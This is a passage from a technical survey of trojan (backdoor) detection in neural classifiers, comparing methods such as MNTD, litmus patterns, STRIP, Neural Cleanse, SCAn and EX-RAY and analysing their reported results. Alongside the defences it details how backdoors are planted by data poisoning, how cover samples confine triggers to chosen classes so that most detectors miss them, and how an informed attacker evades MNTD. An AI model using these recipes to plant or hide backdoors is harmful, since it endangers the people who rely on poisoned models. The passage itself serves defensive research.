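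*DeBUGCN* (2025), which proposes a later detector, describes ULPs as trained on thousands of labelled models. Most of the original experiments used slightly fewer for each detector: 900 for MNIST, 800 for CIFAR10 and 1,000 for each GTSRB set. The *Universal Litmus Patterns* code instructions recommend 1,000 for CIFAR10 and 2,000 for Tiny ImageNet, plus 200 for testing in each case.

It is less clear how few training networks ULPs need. *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks* (2021) tested them as a baseline on a set of only 120 ResNet-18s for CIFAR10, half of them trojaned. ULPs had an AUC of 0.55, barely above chance, although the networks shared one architecture and one trigger shape. Kolouri and colleagues had reached 0.99 on CIFAR10 with 800 training networks and various triggers.

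The small number of examples is the most likely reason for the difference. But it can't be the only weakness, because in the same comparison the detector's AUCs were just 0.62 and 0.63 on two larger sets of TrojAI networks, even though it used 500 networks in each pass.

Detectors that learn from labelled models remained in use after ULPs. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) applies logistic regression to a network's weights instead of its outputs. Its main evaluation covers only TrojAI rounds that supply at least 40 training models for each architecture. That minimum is far below the hundreds used for ULPs, but a defender still needs examples for every architecture and white-box access to the weights.

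## Meta Neural Trojan Detection: a classifier trained on thousands of small models

For Universal Litmus Patterns, the defender must supply a collection of networks already labelled clean or trojaned. Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), introduced by Xu and colleagues, also in 2019, works in much the same way but includes a procedure for making the collection. It suits a defender who has only a little clean data and doesn't know what kind of trojan to expect.

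Xu and colleagues, who developed MNTD, and Kolouri and colleagues, who developed litmus patterns, both trained their own networks for the detector to learn from. The methods are therefore more alike than *ArcGen* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) suggests when it describes MNTD as learning from shadow models that simulate trojans, and litmus patterns as learning from real-world models. But Kolouri and colleagues used a small set of hand-made triggers, while Xu and colleagues generated a random trigger for each trojaned model and gave the defender only 2% of the training data.

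MNTD has three steps:

1. Train many clean and trojaned shadow models on the small clean dataset.
2. Use them to learn a few input images, called queries, together with a meta-classifier that reads a network's outputs on those queries.
3. Run the queries through the suspect model and let the meta-classifier score it.

### Jumbo learning: a random trojan for every shadow model

Xu and colleagues use a method they call jumbo learning to make trojaned shadow models. For each model, the defender randomly draws a trigger, a target label and a poisoning ratio p between 5% and 50%. The defender then copies a fraction p of the clean images, adds the trigger to the copies, changes their labels to the target label, and trains the model on the clean images and the copies.

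The trigger again follows the formula

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · ((1 − α) · t + α · x)

and the defender draws the mask m, the pattern t and the transparency α at random. Suppose a pixel inside the mask has the value 0.2 in the image and 0.9 in the pattern, and α is 0.6. Its new value is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48. A pixel outside the mask keeps its value of 0.2.

For images, the paper's settings give this mixture of training triggers:

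| Share of trojaned shadow models | Area covered | Transparency α |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Square, 2 × 2 to 5 × 5 pixels | 0 (opaque) |
| 60% | Square, 2 × 2 to 5 × 5 pixels | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| 20% | Whole image | 0.8 to 0.95 |

The same method works for other kinds of data. In sound recordings, the trigger replaces or overlays a stretch of up to 0.2 seconds, and in film reviews it is one or two random words. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* contrasts this variety with the fixed square triggers used to train litmus patterns.

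The clean shadow models need no such variety. They differ from one another only in the random weights they start from.

### Tuning ten queries along with the meta-classifier

MNTD joins the outputs of a network f on all the queries into one long vector, R(f), as in the main litmus-pattern experiments. Xu and colleagues used ten queries. The meta-classifier, a small two-layer neural network, turns this vector into a single score. A higher score means f is more likely to be trojaned.

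The defender looks for the queries and the meta-classifier weights θ that minimise

Σᵢ L(META(R(fᵢ); θ), bᵢ)

where bᵢ is 1 if shadow model i is trojaned and 0 if it is clean, and L penalises wrong scores. The queries start as random noise, and gradient descent adjusts their pixels along with θ, much as it does for litmus patterns. MNTD leaves out the penalty that keeps those patterns smooth.

A defender could also leave the queries as noise and train only the meta-classifier. In Xu and colleagues' tests, this lowered the AUC by as much as 30%. The tuned queries for digit models emphasised small local patterns. Xu and colleagues suspect this is because most of the shadow trojans had small triggers.

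Computing gradients requires the shadow models' weights, which the defender has. The defender only needs to run ten queries on the suspect model. Qiu and colleagues note that the released code reads logits, although the MNTD paper defines black-box access as access to class probabilities. Text models require more access because gradient descent can't adjust a word a little at a time. For film reviews, MNTD instead tuned the numerical vectors that stand for words, and feeding these to the suspect model requires access to its embedding layer.

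Comparing outputs also avoids a problem with comparing weights. Two networks can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order, so the same position in their weight lists can hold weights for different neurons. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* reports that its detector did little better than chance on networks trained from random starting weights unless it first sorted the weights within each layer. MNTD's shadow models also start from random weights, but the order of their neurons doesn't affect their outputs.

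### How MNTD compared with four other detectors

Xu and colleagues tested MNTD on five datasets: MNIST digits, CIFAR10 photographs, recordings of ten spoken commands, electricity readings from Irish homes and businesses, and film reviews. The attacker trained on half of each training set, and the defender had a separate 2%, or 1,000 images for CIFAR10.

The defender trained 2,048 clean and 2,048 trojaned shadow models per dataset. These models performed poorly; on CIFAR10, the clean ones classified 39.3% of images correctly, compared with 61.3% for the clean models being tested. The meta-classifier can still learn from such models how a trojan changes a model's outputs.

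For each attack, the researchers tested the detectors on 256 trojaned models and 256 clean ones. "Patch" below means that the trigger replaced a small part of the input, and "blended" that it covered all of it faintly. The AUCs were:

| Dataset and trigger | Activation clustering | Neural Cleanse | Spectral signatures | STRIP | MNTD, one-class | MNTD, jumbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, patch | 73.3% | 92.4% | 56.1% | 85.1% | 61.6% | 99.8% |
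| MNIST, blended | 78.6% | 89.9% | ≤50% | 66.1% | ≤50% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR10, patch | 86.0% | 53.7% | 88.4% | 85.6% | 64.0% | 92.0% |
| CIFAR10, blended | 74.6% | 57.2% | 58.6% | 81.5% | 73.8% | 95.5% |
| Speech, patch | 79.7% | 91.2% | ≤50% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 99.9% |
| Speech, blended | 82.9% | 96.7% | ≤50% | 85.9% | 85.9% | 99.8% |
| Electricity, patch | 56.1% | Not applicable | 56.5% | ≤50% | 94.4% | 98.1% |
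| Electricity, blended | 93.5% | Not applicable | ≤50% | ≤50% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Film reviews, phrase | 88.3% | Not applicable | 95.7% | Not applicable | ≤50% | 89.2% |

Jumbo MNTD had the highest AUC in every row but the last, and averaged 97%. Neural Cleanse has no entries for electricity and reviews because those tasks have only two classes.

STRIP and spectral signatures were not designed to assess whole models, so their figures are a poor measure of how well they do what they were designed for. To score a whole model, Xu and colleagues averaged each method's score over all training samples. They acknowledge that a direct comparison is unfair.

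Averaging STRIP's entropy scores over a training set hides most of the difference between clean and trojaned images. In the original STRIP tests, clean CIFAR10 images had an average entropy of about 1 bit, and images with an opaque trigger had almost none. If 5% of the training images carry the trigger, the average falls by only about 0.05 bits, while the clean averages of two CIFAR10 models in those tests differed by 0.14 bits. Averaging spectral signature scores works no better, because the average for a class is the variance of its features along one direction, which can differ between two networks for reasons unrelated to trojans.

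The comparison with Neural Cleanse is fairer because both methods assess whole models. Neural Cleanse did well on digits and speech but was near chance on CIFAR10, where Kolouri and colleagues' variant also scored only 0.59. The CIFAR10 networks had low accuracy in both studies, which may have made trigger inversion harder.

This experiment also favored MNTD because the shadow models had the same architecture as the models under test. In addition, the test triggers came from nearly the same random distribution as the training triggers, although Xu and colleagues excluded exact repeats.

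*Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) supports the main claim with a result from another field, malware classification. It trained MNTD on 4,608 shadow models, again with 2% of the clean training data, and MNTD reached an AUC of 0.919 on 128 clean and 128 trojaned models.

### Learning from clean models only

In the one-class version of MNTD, the meta-classifier learns a boundary around most of the clean shadow models and flags any model outside it, so the defender doesn't have to guess what trojans look like. This version doesn't use jumbo learning.

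Its results varied widely. The AUC was almost 100% for blended triggers in electricity data, but no better than chance for blended triggers on digits, trigger phrases in film reviews, or the parameter attack on either MNIST or CIFAR10. Xu and colleagues leave the explanation to future work.

Part of the explanation may be that the shadow models perform worse than the models the defender wants to check. A one-class detector's examples of normal models are all trained on very little data, so a well-trained clean model may also look abnormal. This can't be the full explanation, because one-class detection worked well on the electricity models, where the shadow models were also worse at their own task (an AUC of 79.7%, against 95.9% for the models being checked).

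### Large triggers and unfamiliar attacks

To see whether MNTD depends on the triggers used in training, Xu and colleagues tested it on five new shapes, most of them much larger than a 5 × 5 square:

| Trigger shape | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 96.7% | 89.4% |
| Corners | 98.7% | 93.1% |
| Diagonal | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Heart | 99.0% | 93.8% |
| Watermark | 99.9% | 97.3% |

These AUCs are about as high as those for the familiar triggers. Under the paper's settings, a fifth of the trojaned shadow models had a trigger that covered the whole image. Only the small training triggers changed at most 5 × 5 pixels, but the paper says this of all of them and therefore presents the result as a test of generalisation to size.

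The test triggers still had new shapes. If they were opaque, their combination of a large area with a strong pattern was also new, because every full-image trigger in training was faint. The result is therefore reasonable evidence that MNTD can detect large triggers, but not that it could do so after training only on small ones. Kolouri and colleagues ran a test closer to that with litmus patterns, and performance dropped noticeably when the training and test triggers differed in size.

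The detector also worked well on scattered triggers. Its AUC was 100% on MNIST and 97.0% on CIFAR10 when the trigger was a single pixel in each corner, and 94.3% on film reviews when the trigger was "yes" added at the start and "oh" at the end.

Jumbo learning creates trojans only by poisoning data and gives each a single target label. The meta-classifier still detected other kinds of attack, with an AUC above 98% in all three all-to-all tests. Against the parameter attack, its AUC was 99.99% on MNIST and 98.9% on CIFAR10, where Neural Cleanse was close to chance. MNTD also detected latent trojans, which stay dormant until the user fine-tunes the model. It inspected these models after fine-tuning and reached AUCs of 99.1% and 92.8%.

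### Six unseen networks, and a harder retest

In the tests so far, the defender knew the suspect model's architecture. Xu and colleagues dropped this assumption in an experiment on photographs of cats and dogs from ImageNet. They took six standard networks, trained the meta-classifier on shadow models of five, and tested it on the sixth. They repeated this for each network:

| Architecture left out of training | AUC |
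|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 81.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 84.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 89.8% |
| DenseNet-169 | 82.0% |
| MobileNet v2 | 87.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 85.9% |

The paper gives inconsistent numbers of shadow models. It reports 64 for each of the five architectures, half of them trojaned, which makes 320, but states the total as 640. The higher total would fit 64 clean and 64 trojaned models per architecture.

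Each AUC comes from only 16 clean and 16 trojaned test models. By a common approximation, an AUC of 81% then has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so the differences between the six networks mean little. Together, though, the results are clearly better than chance. They also don't seem to depend on having a similar network in the training set. The meta-classifier tested on the unseen ResNet-18 had trained on ResNet-50, but it did at least as well on MobileNet and GoogLeNet, which had no similar network in training.

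The task was easy in other respects because it had just two classes and the trojans in the test models came from the same random distribution as those in the shadow models. The defender also had 10% of the training data instead of 2%, because networks for these larger photographs are harder to train.

A survey from the following year, *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), reports that MNTD appears to detect trojans in architectures outside its training pool. Yang and colleagues came to a much less favourable conclusion when they retested it. They trained MNTD on 256 clean and 256 trojaned models for each of three architectures, then tested it on those and on three others. These are the AUCs for patch triggers on GTSRB traffic signs, with two choices of training architectures:

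| Architecture tested | Trained on simple CNN, SENet18, ResNet18 | Trained on MobileNetV2, SENet18, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple CNN | 96.8% | 53.2% (unseen) |
| SENet18 | 86.8% | 91.1% |
| ResNet18 | 88.6% | 95.2% |
| MobileNetV2 | 56.8% (unseen) | 88.2% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 51.7% (unseen) | 81.6% (unseen) |
| EfficientNetB0 | 51.7% (unseen) | 68.0% (unseen) |

In the left-hand column, MNTD is hardly better than chance on any unseen architecture. Replacing the simple convolutional network with MobileNetV2 raised the AUC on ShuffleNetV2 by 30 points. MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2 are both compact networks designed for phones, so the meta-classifier may have learned something that applies to such networks.

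Training MNTD on more architectures doesn't always help. When Yang and colleagues trained it on only ResNet18 and MobileNetV2, it scored 72.2% on ShuffleNetV2, compared with 51.7% when they used three architectures that didn't include MobileNetV2.

Yang and colleagues were promoting a rival detector that adjusts for differences between architectures, so they had a motive to show that MNTD could not. However, they gave the defender a generous 45% of the training set. They used 43 classes where Xu and colleagues used two, and three training architectures instead of five. These are the main differences between the experiments, and either could explain the lower AUCs. A defender who knows nothing about a model's architecture should treat the original figures of 81% to 90% as what MNTD can do on an easy task with a varied training set.

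### No usable verdict on a single model

Qiu and colleagues object that, even when the architecture is known, a defender with one model needs a threshold as well as a good AUC, and the MNTD paper doesn't explain how to choose one. The released code uses the median score of the test models. This works if the defender has a large batch of models and knows that half are trojaned, which no real defender does.

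They tried the median score of the shadow models as the threshold instead, since a defender can calculate it in advance. Across five meta-classifiers for MNIST and five for CIFAR10, accuracy was between 49.8% and 52.5%, about the same as guessing. One of the MNIST meta-classifiers had a median score of −4.69 on its shadow models and 15.70 on the test models. With that gap, nearly every test model scores above the threshold, whether or not it contains a trojan.

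An earlier paper, *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021), describes the same problem in a test of 20 clean and 20 trojaned VGG16 networks, nearly all of which scored above the threshold. It shares several authors with Qiu and colleagues' study, so it isn't independent confirmation.

This probably happens because the shadow models and the test models were trained differently. A defender could correct for this by scoring some clean models trained the way the supplier trained theirs. But that requires as much data as the supplier had, and MNTD is designed to need only 2% of that.

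### Detecting trojans or detecting thorough training

Qiu and colleagues also question what the meta-classifier responds to. In the original setup, both clean and trojaned CIFAR10 test models trained for four epochs. When the researchers trained the clean models for eight epochs, leaving the trojaned models and the meta-classifier unchanged, the AUC for patch triggers fell from 96% to 50%. Training the clean models in smaller batches or on more data also lowered the AUC.

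This effect does not show up in the original settings because the shadow and test models happen to receive the same number of weight updates. The shadow models trained for 100 epochs on 1,000 images and the test models for four epochs on 25,000, which in batches of 100 is 1,000 updates each, not counting the poisoned copies. At eight epochs, the clean test models received 2,000.

Qiu and colleagues conclude that the meta-classifier gives high scores to well-trained models. Trojaned models score high in the original setup, they suggest, because a network learns a trigger quickly and thoroughly even when it has barely learned the main task. They then trained 40 VGG11 networks on CIFAR10 to convergence, half of them trojaned:

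| Epochs for clean models | Epochs for trojaned models | Median score, clean | Median score, trojaned | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 46.8 | 45.2 | 43.2% |
| 100 | 50 | 82.9 | 45.2 | 13.3% |

An AUC of 13.3% means that in about 87% of pairs, the meta-classifier rated the clean model as more suspicious than the trojaned one.

Some of these tests are harsh, because training only the clean models for longer makes the two groups differ in a way unrelated to trojans. The VGG11 test changed the architecture as well as the training time. However, both groups were trained alike in the 50-epoch row, and the detector still showed no sign of detecting trojans. Suppliers also train for different lengths of time, so a detector whose output depends on training time will make mistakes in use.

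Yang and colleagues' results support the criticism only in part. Their clean CIFAR10 models were about 90% accurate, and MNTD's AUC for patch triggers was 68% to 71% even on architectures used to train it, far below the original 92%. On traffic signs, its AUC was still 87% to 97% although the models were about 95% accurate, so accurate models don't always defeat MNTD. The shadow models in that study were also well trained, which suggests that the mismatch between shadow and target models matters more than accuracy itself. Varying the training time among the shadow models might reduce the problem, although training some of them thoroughly would take more computation.

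### The price of the shadow models

The defender only has to collect a small, clean labelled dataset, which doesn't have to come from the same source as the supplier's data. Xu and colleagues replaced the MNIST images with images from USPS, another set of handwritten digits, and the AUC stayed at about 99%. For CIFAR10, they used the ten closest classes from Tiny ImageNet, with rockets in place of aeroplanes and camels in place of horses. The AUC fell from 92.0% to 83.4% for patch triggers and from 95.5% to 93.8% for blended triggers.

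Yang and colleagues trained MNTD on models for ten ImageNet classes and tested it on models for ten different classes. With patch triggers, it scored between 72.5% and 87.1% on the three architectures it had trained on. These scores are higher than one might expect, since each input to the meta-classifier stood for a different class in testing than in training.

On MNIST, each shadow model took about 12 seconds to train and the meta-classifier took 125 seconds, so training all 4,096 shadow models and the meta-classifier would take about 14 hours on one graphics card. MNTD then checked each model in 2.6 milliseconds, compared with 57 seconds for Neural Cleanse. At those speeds, MNTD takes less time overall than Neural Cleanse if the defender has more than about 860 MNIST models to check.

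Fewer shadow models may be enough. Xu and colleagues report good results with 128 clean and 128 trojaned models, which would take less than an hour to train and lower the break-even point to about 56 models. A later detector, *Prompting the Unseen* (2024), needs only about 20 shadow models and one type of attack. Its reported AUC on CIFAR10 is 1.0 for both patch and blended triggers, compared with 0.92 and 0.955 for MNTD. The MNTD figures match those in the original MNTD paper, so the two detectors may not have been tested on the same models.

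Qiu and colleagues object that 14 hours is longer than it takes to train a good model, which they put at about one hour for a ResNet50. This is a fair point against using MNTD to check a model whose training the user outsourced, because that user has the full dataset. It doesn't apply to someone who has 2% of the data, which is too little to train a good model. MNTD takes longer on larger networks for both kinds of user, though, and Xu and colleagues cut the number of shadow models in their ImageNet test to save time.

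### A randomised version for attackers who know the detector

An attacker who has the queries and the meta-classifier can evade standard MNTD with a chance above 99%, according to a poster by Xu and colleagues. Their countermeasure fixes the meta-classifier's weights at random values and tunes only the queries. The defender can draw new weights for each batch of models, so even an attacker who knows the whole procedure can't know which weights are in use. Redrawing them adds little computation because the shadow models can be reused.

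| Dataset and trigger | Randomised MNTD, ordinary trojans | Randomised MNTD, informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, patch | 99.4% | 88.5% |
| MNIST, blended | 99.5% | 81.9% |
| CIFAR10, patch | 97.0% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR10, blended | 84.4% | 75.6% |
| Speech, patch | 96.6% | 88.9% |
| Speech, blended | 91.9% | 90.5% |
| Electricity, patch | 99.9% | 97.3% |
| Electricity, blended | 100.0% | 88.8% |
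| Film reviews, phrase | 96.8% | 94.8% |

On ordinary trojans, the randomised version has an average AUC of 96%, only a point below the standard one, although it does much worse on blended CIFAR10 triggers. Against the informed attacker, its average is 89%. The paper summarises this as around 90%, while the poster claims only "some robustness". The poster's more cautious wording seems right, since Xu and colleagues designed both the attack and the defence, and AUC doesn't determine where to set the threshold.

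## Triggers that work only on chosen classes

Most of the attacks in the detectors' original tests used triggers that worked on every class or were not restricted to particular ones. An attacker often needs a trigger to work only on chosen classes. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a face-recognition system that mistakes one crooked administrator for the chief executive when he wears the trigger, but still recognises everyone else who wears it. Such a trojan is easy to make and defeats most of the tests described so far.

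### How cover samples confine a trojan

Suppose an attacker wants a sticker to make a network classify stop signs as speed-limit signs, but to have no effect on warning signs. Poisoning only images of stop signs is not enough, because the network can fit them by learning that the sticker means "speed limit" on any sign, and nothing in the training data contradicts this rule.

Tang and colleagues measured how far such a trigger spreads on GTSRB. They put the trigger on images from between one and ten source classes, relabelled them as the target class and added no cover samples. These are averages over five runs:

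| Source classes | Poisoned images | Success on source classes | Success on images of all classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 99.6% | 54.6% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 99.1% | 83.1% |
| 10 | 2,000 | 99.4% | 95.8% |

Even with one source class and 200 poisoned images, the trigger worked on more than half of all images. It also worked on at least 98.7% of random pictures that belonged to none of the classes. The network had learned to recognise the trigger separately from the sign.

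Cover samples, such as warning signs that have the sticker but keep their true label, make the rule "sticker means speed limit" fail. The rule "stop sign means speed limit" also fails, because it misclassifies ordinary stop signs. To fit all the training images, the network has to respond to the combination of sticker and stop sign.

The attacker needs few cover samples. When poisoned images made up 2% of the GTSRB training data, adding cover samples equal to 0.1% of the data, or about 40 images, reduced the trigger's success outside the source class to 12.1%. With 1%, it fell to 4.7%, while success on the source class was 98.0% and accuracy on clean images matched that of an unpoisoned network. The cover samples don't have to come from every class. Tang and colleagues took them from only two when they tested detectors on GTSRB.

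### What the litmus-pattern results cover

These measurements affect how to read the results for Universal Litmus Patterns. Kolouri and colleagues attacked each of their example networks from one source class, but whether a trojan is confined to its source class depends on whether the training data also included cover samples.

If it didn't, many of the triggers probably worked on other classes too, and the high AUCs are weak evidence of how well the method detects confined trojans. The triggers probably spread widely, because Kolouri and colleagues poisoned their data heavily, and in Tang and colleagues' experiment the trigger spread further as the number of poisoned images rose.

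If litmus patterns work because they contain trigger-like shapes, they should also do worse on confined trojans. A source-agnostic trojan should respond to such shapes even when the image shows no recognisable object, as it did to the random pictures with a trigger. A confined trojan also needs features of its source class. A pattern might contain both the shapes and the features, but the optimisation would have to find suitable features for every class an attacker might choose.

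### STRIP's own test

STRIP blends an image with others and flags it if the model stays confident across the blends. This blending can hide a trojan that works only on chosen classes. Mixing a stop sign that carries the sticker with another sign weakens the stop-sign features that the trojan depends on. The trojan may then fail, leaving the prediction about as uncertain as it is for a clean image.

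Gao and colleagues tested this on CIFAR10, using horses as the target and seven of the ten classes as source classes (aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs and frogs). The trigger worked on 98.2% of images from the source classes, but on 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. They then scored 2,000 clean images and 2,000 triggered ones from the source classes.

The two groups had visibly different entropies, but the ranges overlapped. Gao and colleagues suggest that a defender with some triggered images could study the difference and treat inputs with extremely low entropy as suspect. STRIP assumes the defender has none, and the researchers conclude that the method is not effective against these triggers. They give no error rates for the test.

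The test was also fairly easy for STRIP. The trigger was meant to fail only on ships and trucks, so about 80% of randomly chosen blending images came from a source class or the target class. Blending a triggered cat with a dog, for instance, may leave enough of both animals for the trojan to work. With only one source class, far fewer blends would help STRIP detect the trigger.

### Five detectors against one source class

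Tang and colleagues ran that harder test on several detectors. On GTSRB, each trojaned network had one source class, 800 poisoned images and 400 cover samples. On CIFAR10, each had 1,000 poisoned images and 1,500 cover samples from three classes. The table shows each detector's false positive rate when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the trojaned cases. "Ordinary" means a source-agnostic trojan.

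| Detector | GTSRB, ordinary | GTSRB, confined | CIFAR10, ordinary | CIFAR10, confined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 1.82% | 75.4% | 0% | 21.6% |
| SentiNet | 0.08% | 82.6% | 0% | 85.9% |
| Neural Cleanse | 9.4% | 95.3% | 5.36% | 92.5% |
| Activation clustering | 0% | 77.5% | 0% | 21.1% |
| ABS | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 64.3% |
| SCAn, checking classes | 0% | 0.15% | 0% | 0% |
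| SCAn, checking single images | 0.20% | 0.32% | 0.19% | 0.47% |

Flagging cases at random would give a false positive rate of 95%, so Neural Cleanse had essentially no ability to identify the target label. STRIP and activation clustering kept some of their detection ability, especially on CIFAR10, but a system that rejects one clean image in five is of little use.

Tang and colleagues attribute STRIP's better result on CIFAR10 to the dataset having fewer classes than GTSRB. If the defender blends an input with 100 random images, about ten of them come from the source class on CIFAR10, but only two or three do on GTSRB. Blending a triggered stop sign with another stop sign preserves the features the trojan needs. The researchers therefore gave STRIP an unrealistic advantage by blending every input only with images from the source class. The false positive rate was still 54.2% on GTSRB and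 11.3% on CIFAR10, because combining two pictures of the same class also destroys some of that class's features.

SentiNet, another detector that checks inputs, cuts out the region that most influences the prediction and pastes it onto clean images. A source-agnostic trigger changes the labels of those images too, but a trigger confined to chosen classes mostly doesn't. SentiNet failed to detect confined triggers even when Tang and colleagues assumed it had located them correctly.

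A class-specific trigger sends only images from chosen classes to the target label, so the change that Neural Cleanse recovers for that label is about as large as for any other. Tang and colleagues checked 1,376 trojaned GTSRB networks using the usual anomaly-index threshold of 2. The index exceeded 2 for 89 of the target labels (6.5%) and 3,096 of the 57,792 clean labels (5.4%).

A separate experiment without confined trojans varied the share of images on which the trigger worked. As the share rose, the recovered trigger shrank, and it became an outlier at about 50%. Neural Cleanse might therefore detect a trojan with one source class if the attacker leaves out the cover samples. Without them, such triggers worked on at least 54.6% of images.

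Activation clustering works only if the poisoned images form a separate group, as they do when the trigger alone determines the prediction. With cover samples, the network's response depends on the trigger and the sign together, and in Tang and colleagues' plots the poisoned images were mixed in with the clean ones.

Tang and colleagues judged the clusters by their silhouette scores. Exclusionary reclassification is a more reliable test and might have done better, but it also needs clusters that separate most of the poisoned samples. They say that spectral signatures fail too, but give no figures.

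Tang and colleagues suggest that a trojan that works only on chosen classes may use several neurons, and that features of the source class account for part of those neurons' activity. If so, ABS would reveal less, because it varies one neuron at a time.

### SCAn: separating the class from its variation

SCAn (statistical contamination analyzer) is Tang and colleagues' own detector. It treats the activations r of the network's second-to-last layer as the sum of two parts:

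r = μ + ε

All images of a class share the identity μ, while the variation ε differs from image to image, such as the lighting on a sign or the expression on a face. SCAn assumes that the variation follows the same distribution in every class, since people of any identity can smile. A poisoned speed-limit class then contains two identities, one for real speed-limit signs and one for stop signs with stickers, with the same kind of variation around each.

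To find such a class, the defender:

1. runs some clean images and the suspect training images through the network;
2. uses the clean images to estimate S, the covariance matrix of the variation, which describes how much the activations normally vary in each direction;
3. splits each class of suspect images into two groups, adjusting the groups until they stop changing;
4. calculates how much better two identities fit the class than one;
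5. flags any class for which the improvement is abnormally large.

The improvement in step 4 is

J = Σ [(r − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (r − μ) − (r − μⱼ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (r − μⱼ)]

Here μ is the identity estimated for the whole class, μⱼ is the one for the group that contains the image, and the sum runs over all images in the class. Multiplying by S⁻¹ reduces the weight of directions in which images normally vary a lot.

This weighting is SCAn's main advantage over ordinary clustering. Suppose a class has 100 images, 20 of them poisoned. One activation depends on lighting and has a standard deviation of 10. Another has a standard deviation of 1, and the poisoned images lie 4 units from the clean ones along it. If the lighting values are normally distributed, splitting the class into bright and dark images reduces the sum of squared distances by about 6,370. Splitting off the poisoned images reduces it by 256, so k-means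 would split the class by lighting.

SCAn divides each reduction by the normal variance, which is 100 for lighting and 1 for the other activation. The scores become about 64 and 256, so the poisoned group now gives the better split.

A clean class would also score about 64 in this example, because splitting any class in two improves the fit somewhat. SCAn therefore rescales J and measures each class's distance from the median across classes, as Neural Cleanse's anomaly index does, but with a threshold of e², or about 7.39.

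In the comparison above, SCAn caught 95% of the poisoned GTSRB classes and wrongly flagged 0.15% of the clean ones. With 42 clean classes in each network, this means about one false alarm for every 16 networks. Tang and colleagues set the threshold to reach that 95% detection rate, which a defender without known trojans to test on couldn't do. However, in smaller tests on GTSRB, ImageNet and a face dataset with 647,608 identities, the target class scored orders of magnitude above the clean ones, so the exact threshold may not matter much.

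### The data SCAn needs

SCAn needs clean images with correct labels because it uses the labels to separate identity from variation. Tang and colleagues used 1,000 clean images for the comparison. In another test, clean images equal to 0.3% of the dataset were enough. For GTSRB, that would be about 118 images, fewer than three per class. SCAn still worked when up to 17% of the supposedly clean images in each class were contaminated.

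The defender must also have images that carry the trigger, a requirement that is harder to meet. These images can come from the poisoned training set or arrive while the model is in use. In the second case, SCAn needs about 50 triggered images before it can reliably detect more, so an attacker who needs the trojan only once would succeed. The method also needs white-box access, and Tang and colleagues tested it only on image classifiers.

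The comparison between classes fails if too many of them are targets. With clean data equal to 1% of the training set, SCAn began to miss target classes once the attacker used eight or more triggers with different targets. With 18%, it could handle 21 target classes out of 43, but it still relies on fewer than half of the classes being targets.

Tang and colleagues tested whether an attacker who knew about SCAn could evade it by optimising the trigger to lower the target class's score. They retrained the network after every change to the trigger, but after 10,000 rounds and a month of computation, the score had not fallen meaningfully. However, they assumed the attacker could only poison data. Someone who controls the training could also change how the network represents triggered images, so the result doesn't extend to a model from an untrusted supplier.

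### Searching every pair of classes

A defender with a downloaded model and no triggered images can still use trigger inversion by searching separately for each pair of source and target classes. In a network with the stop-sign trojan, some small change turns stop signs into speed-limit signs, even if no small change works on every sign.

The number of searches grows roughly with the square of the number of classes. A model with 43 classes needs 1,806 searches, and the YouTube Face model from the Neural Cleanse experiments, with 1,283 labels, needs about 1.64 million. If each search took the 14.6 seconds that Neural Cleanse needed per label, the YouTube Face model would take about 278 days to check.

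According to Tang and colleagues, Neural Cleanse discusses a divide-and-conquer approach that needs on the order of N log₂ N searches for N classes, or about 233 for 43 classes. They argue that the approach won't work against confined trojans, since Neural Cleanse detected only 6.5% of them. A search over a group of classes can miss the trojan if the group contains even a few classes on which the trigger has no effect.

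More recent methods still require this computation. DISTIL's full version also checks every pair of classes. Its results on TrojAI's round 11 suggest that a defender with enough computing power can search all pairs in models with up to 130 classes, but that the search still makes many mistakes.

Naturally similar classes can also cause false alarms, and the risk grows with the number of class pairs a defender searches.

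### EX-RAY: checking whether a trigger is natural

*Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) presents EX-RAY, a method meant to remove these false alarms. It is based on the idea that a trojan changes a label using features that don't belong to the target class. If a recovered trigger turns a cat into a bird by adding something like a beak, the network may be clean, but if the trigger adds a red circle instead, the network is probably trojaned.

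EX-RAY first uses an existing method, such as ABS or Neural Cleanse, to recover a trigger that makes the model classify images of a victim class V as a target class T. It then compares how the network's internal features differ between V and T images with how they differ between V images with and without the trigger. For each pair of image groups, it calculates a mask that marks the smallest set of features in one layer that, when swapped between the groups, also swaps their predicted labels.

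The exchange has to work in both directions. Otherwise, a pattern that merely hides the cat's features could look unrelated to birds and raise a false alarm. If M₁ and M₂ are the masks for the two comparisons, EX-RAY treats the trigger as natural when

sum(min(M₁, M₂)) > β · min(sum(M₁), sum(M₂))

The left-hand side measures how much the masks overlap, and β sets how much overlap is enough for a trigger to count as natural. Suppose β is 0.8 and the natural difference between cats and birds gives the mask (1, 0.5, 0, 0). A trigger with the mask (0.9, 0.6, 0, 0) overlaps it by 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4, which is more than 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, so EX-RAY classifies it as natural. A trigger with the mask (0, 0, 1, 0.5) has no overlap, so EX-RAY flags the model.

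Liu and colleagues evaluated EX-RAY on 4,246 models with 23 architectures. On rounds 2 to 4 of TrojAI, adding it to ABS removed 78% to 100% of the false alarms but also lost up to 30% of the trojaned models that ABS had caught. Overall accuracy rose by 17 to 41 percentage points. EX-RAY can't recover a trojan that the first method missed, so detecting a class-specific trigger still depends on the first method searching the right pair of classes.

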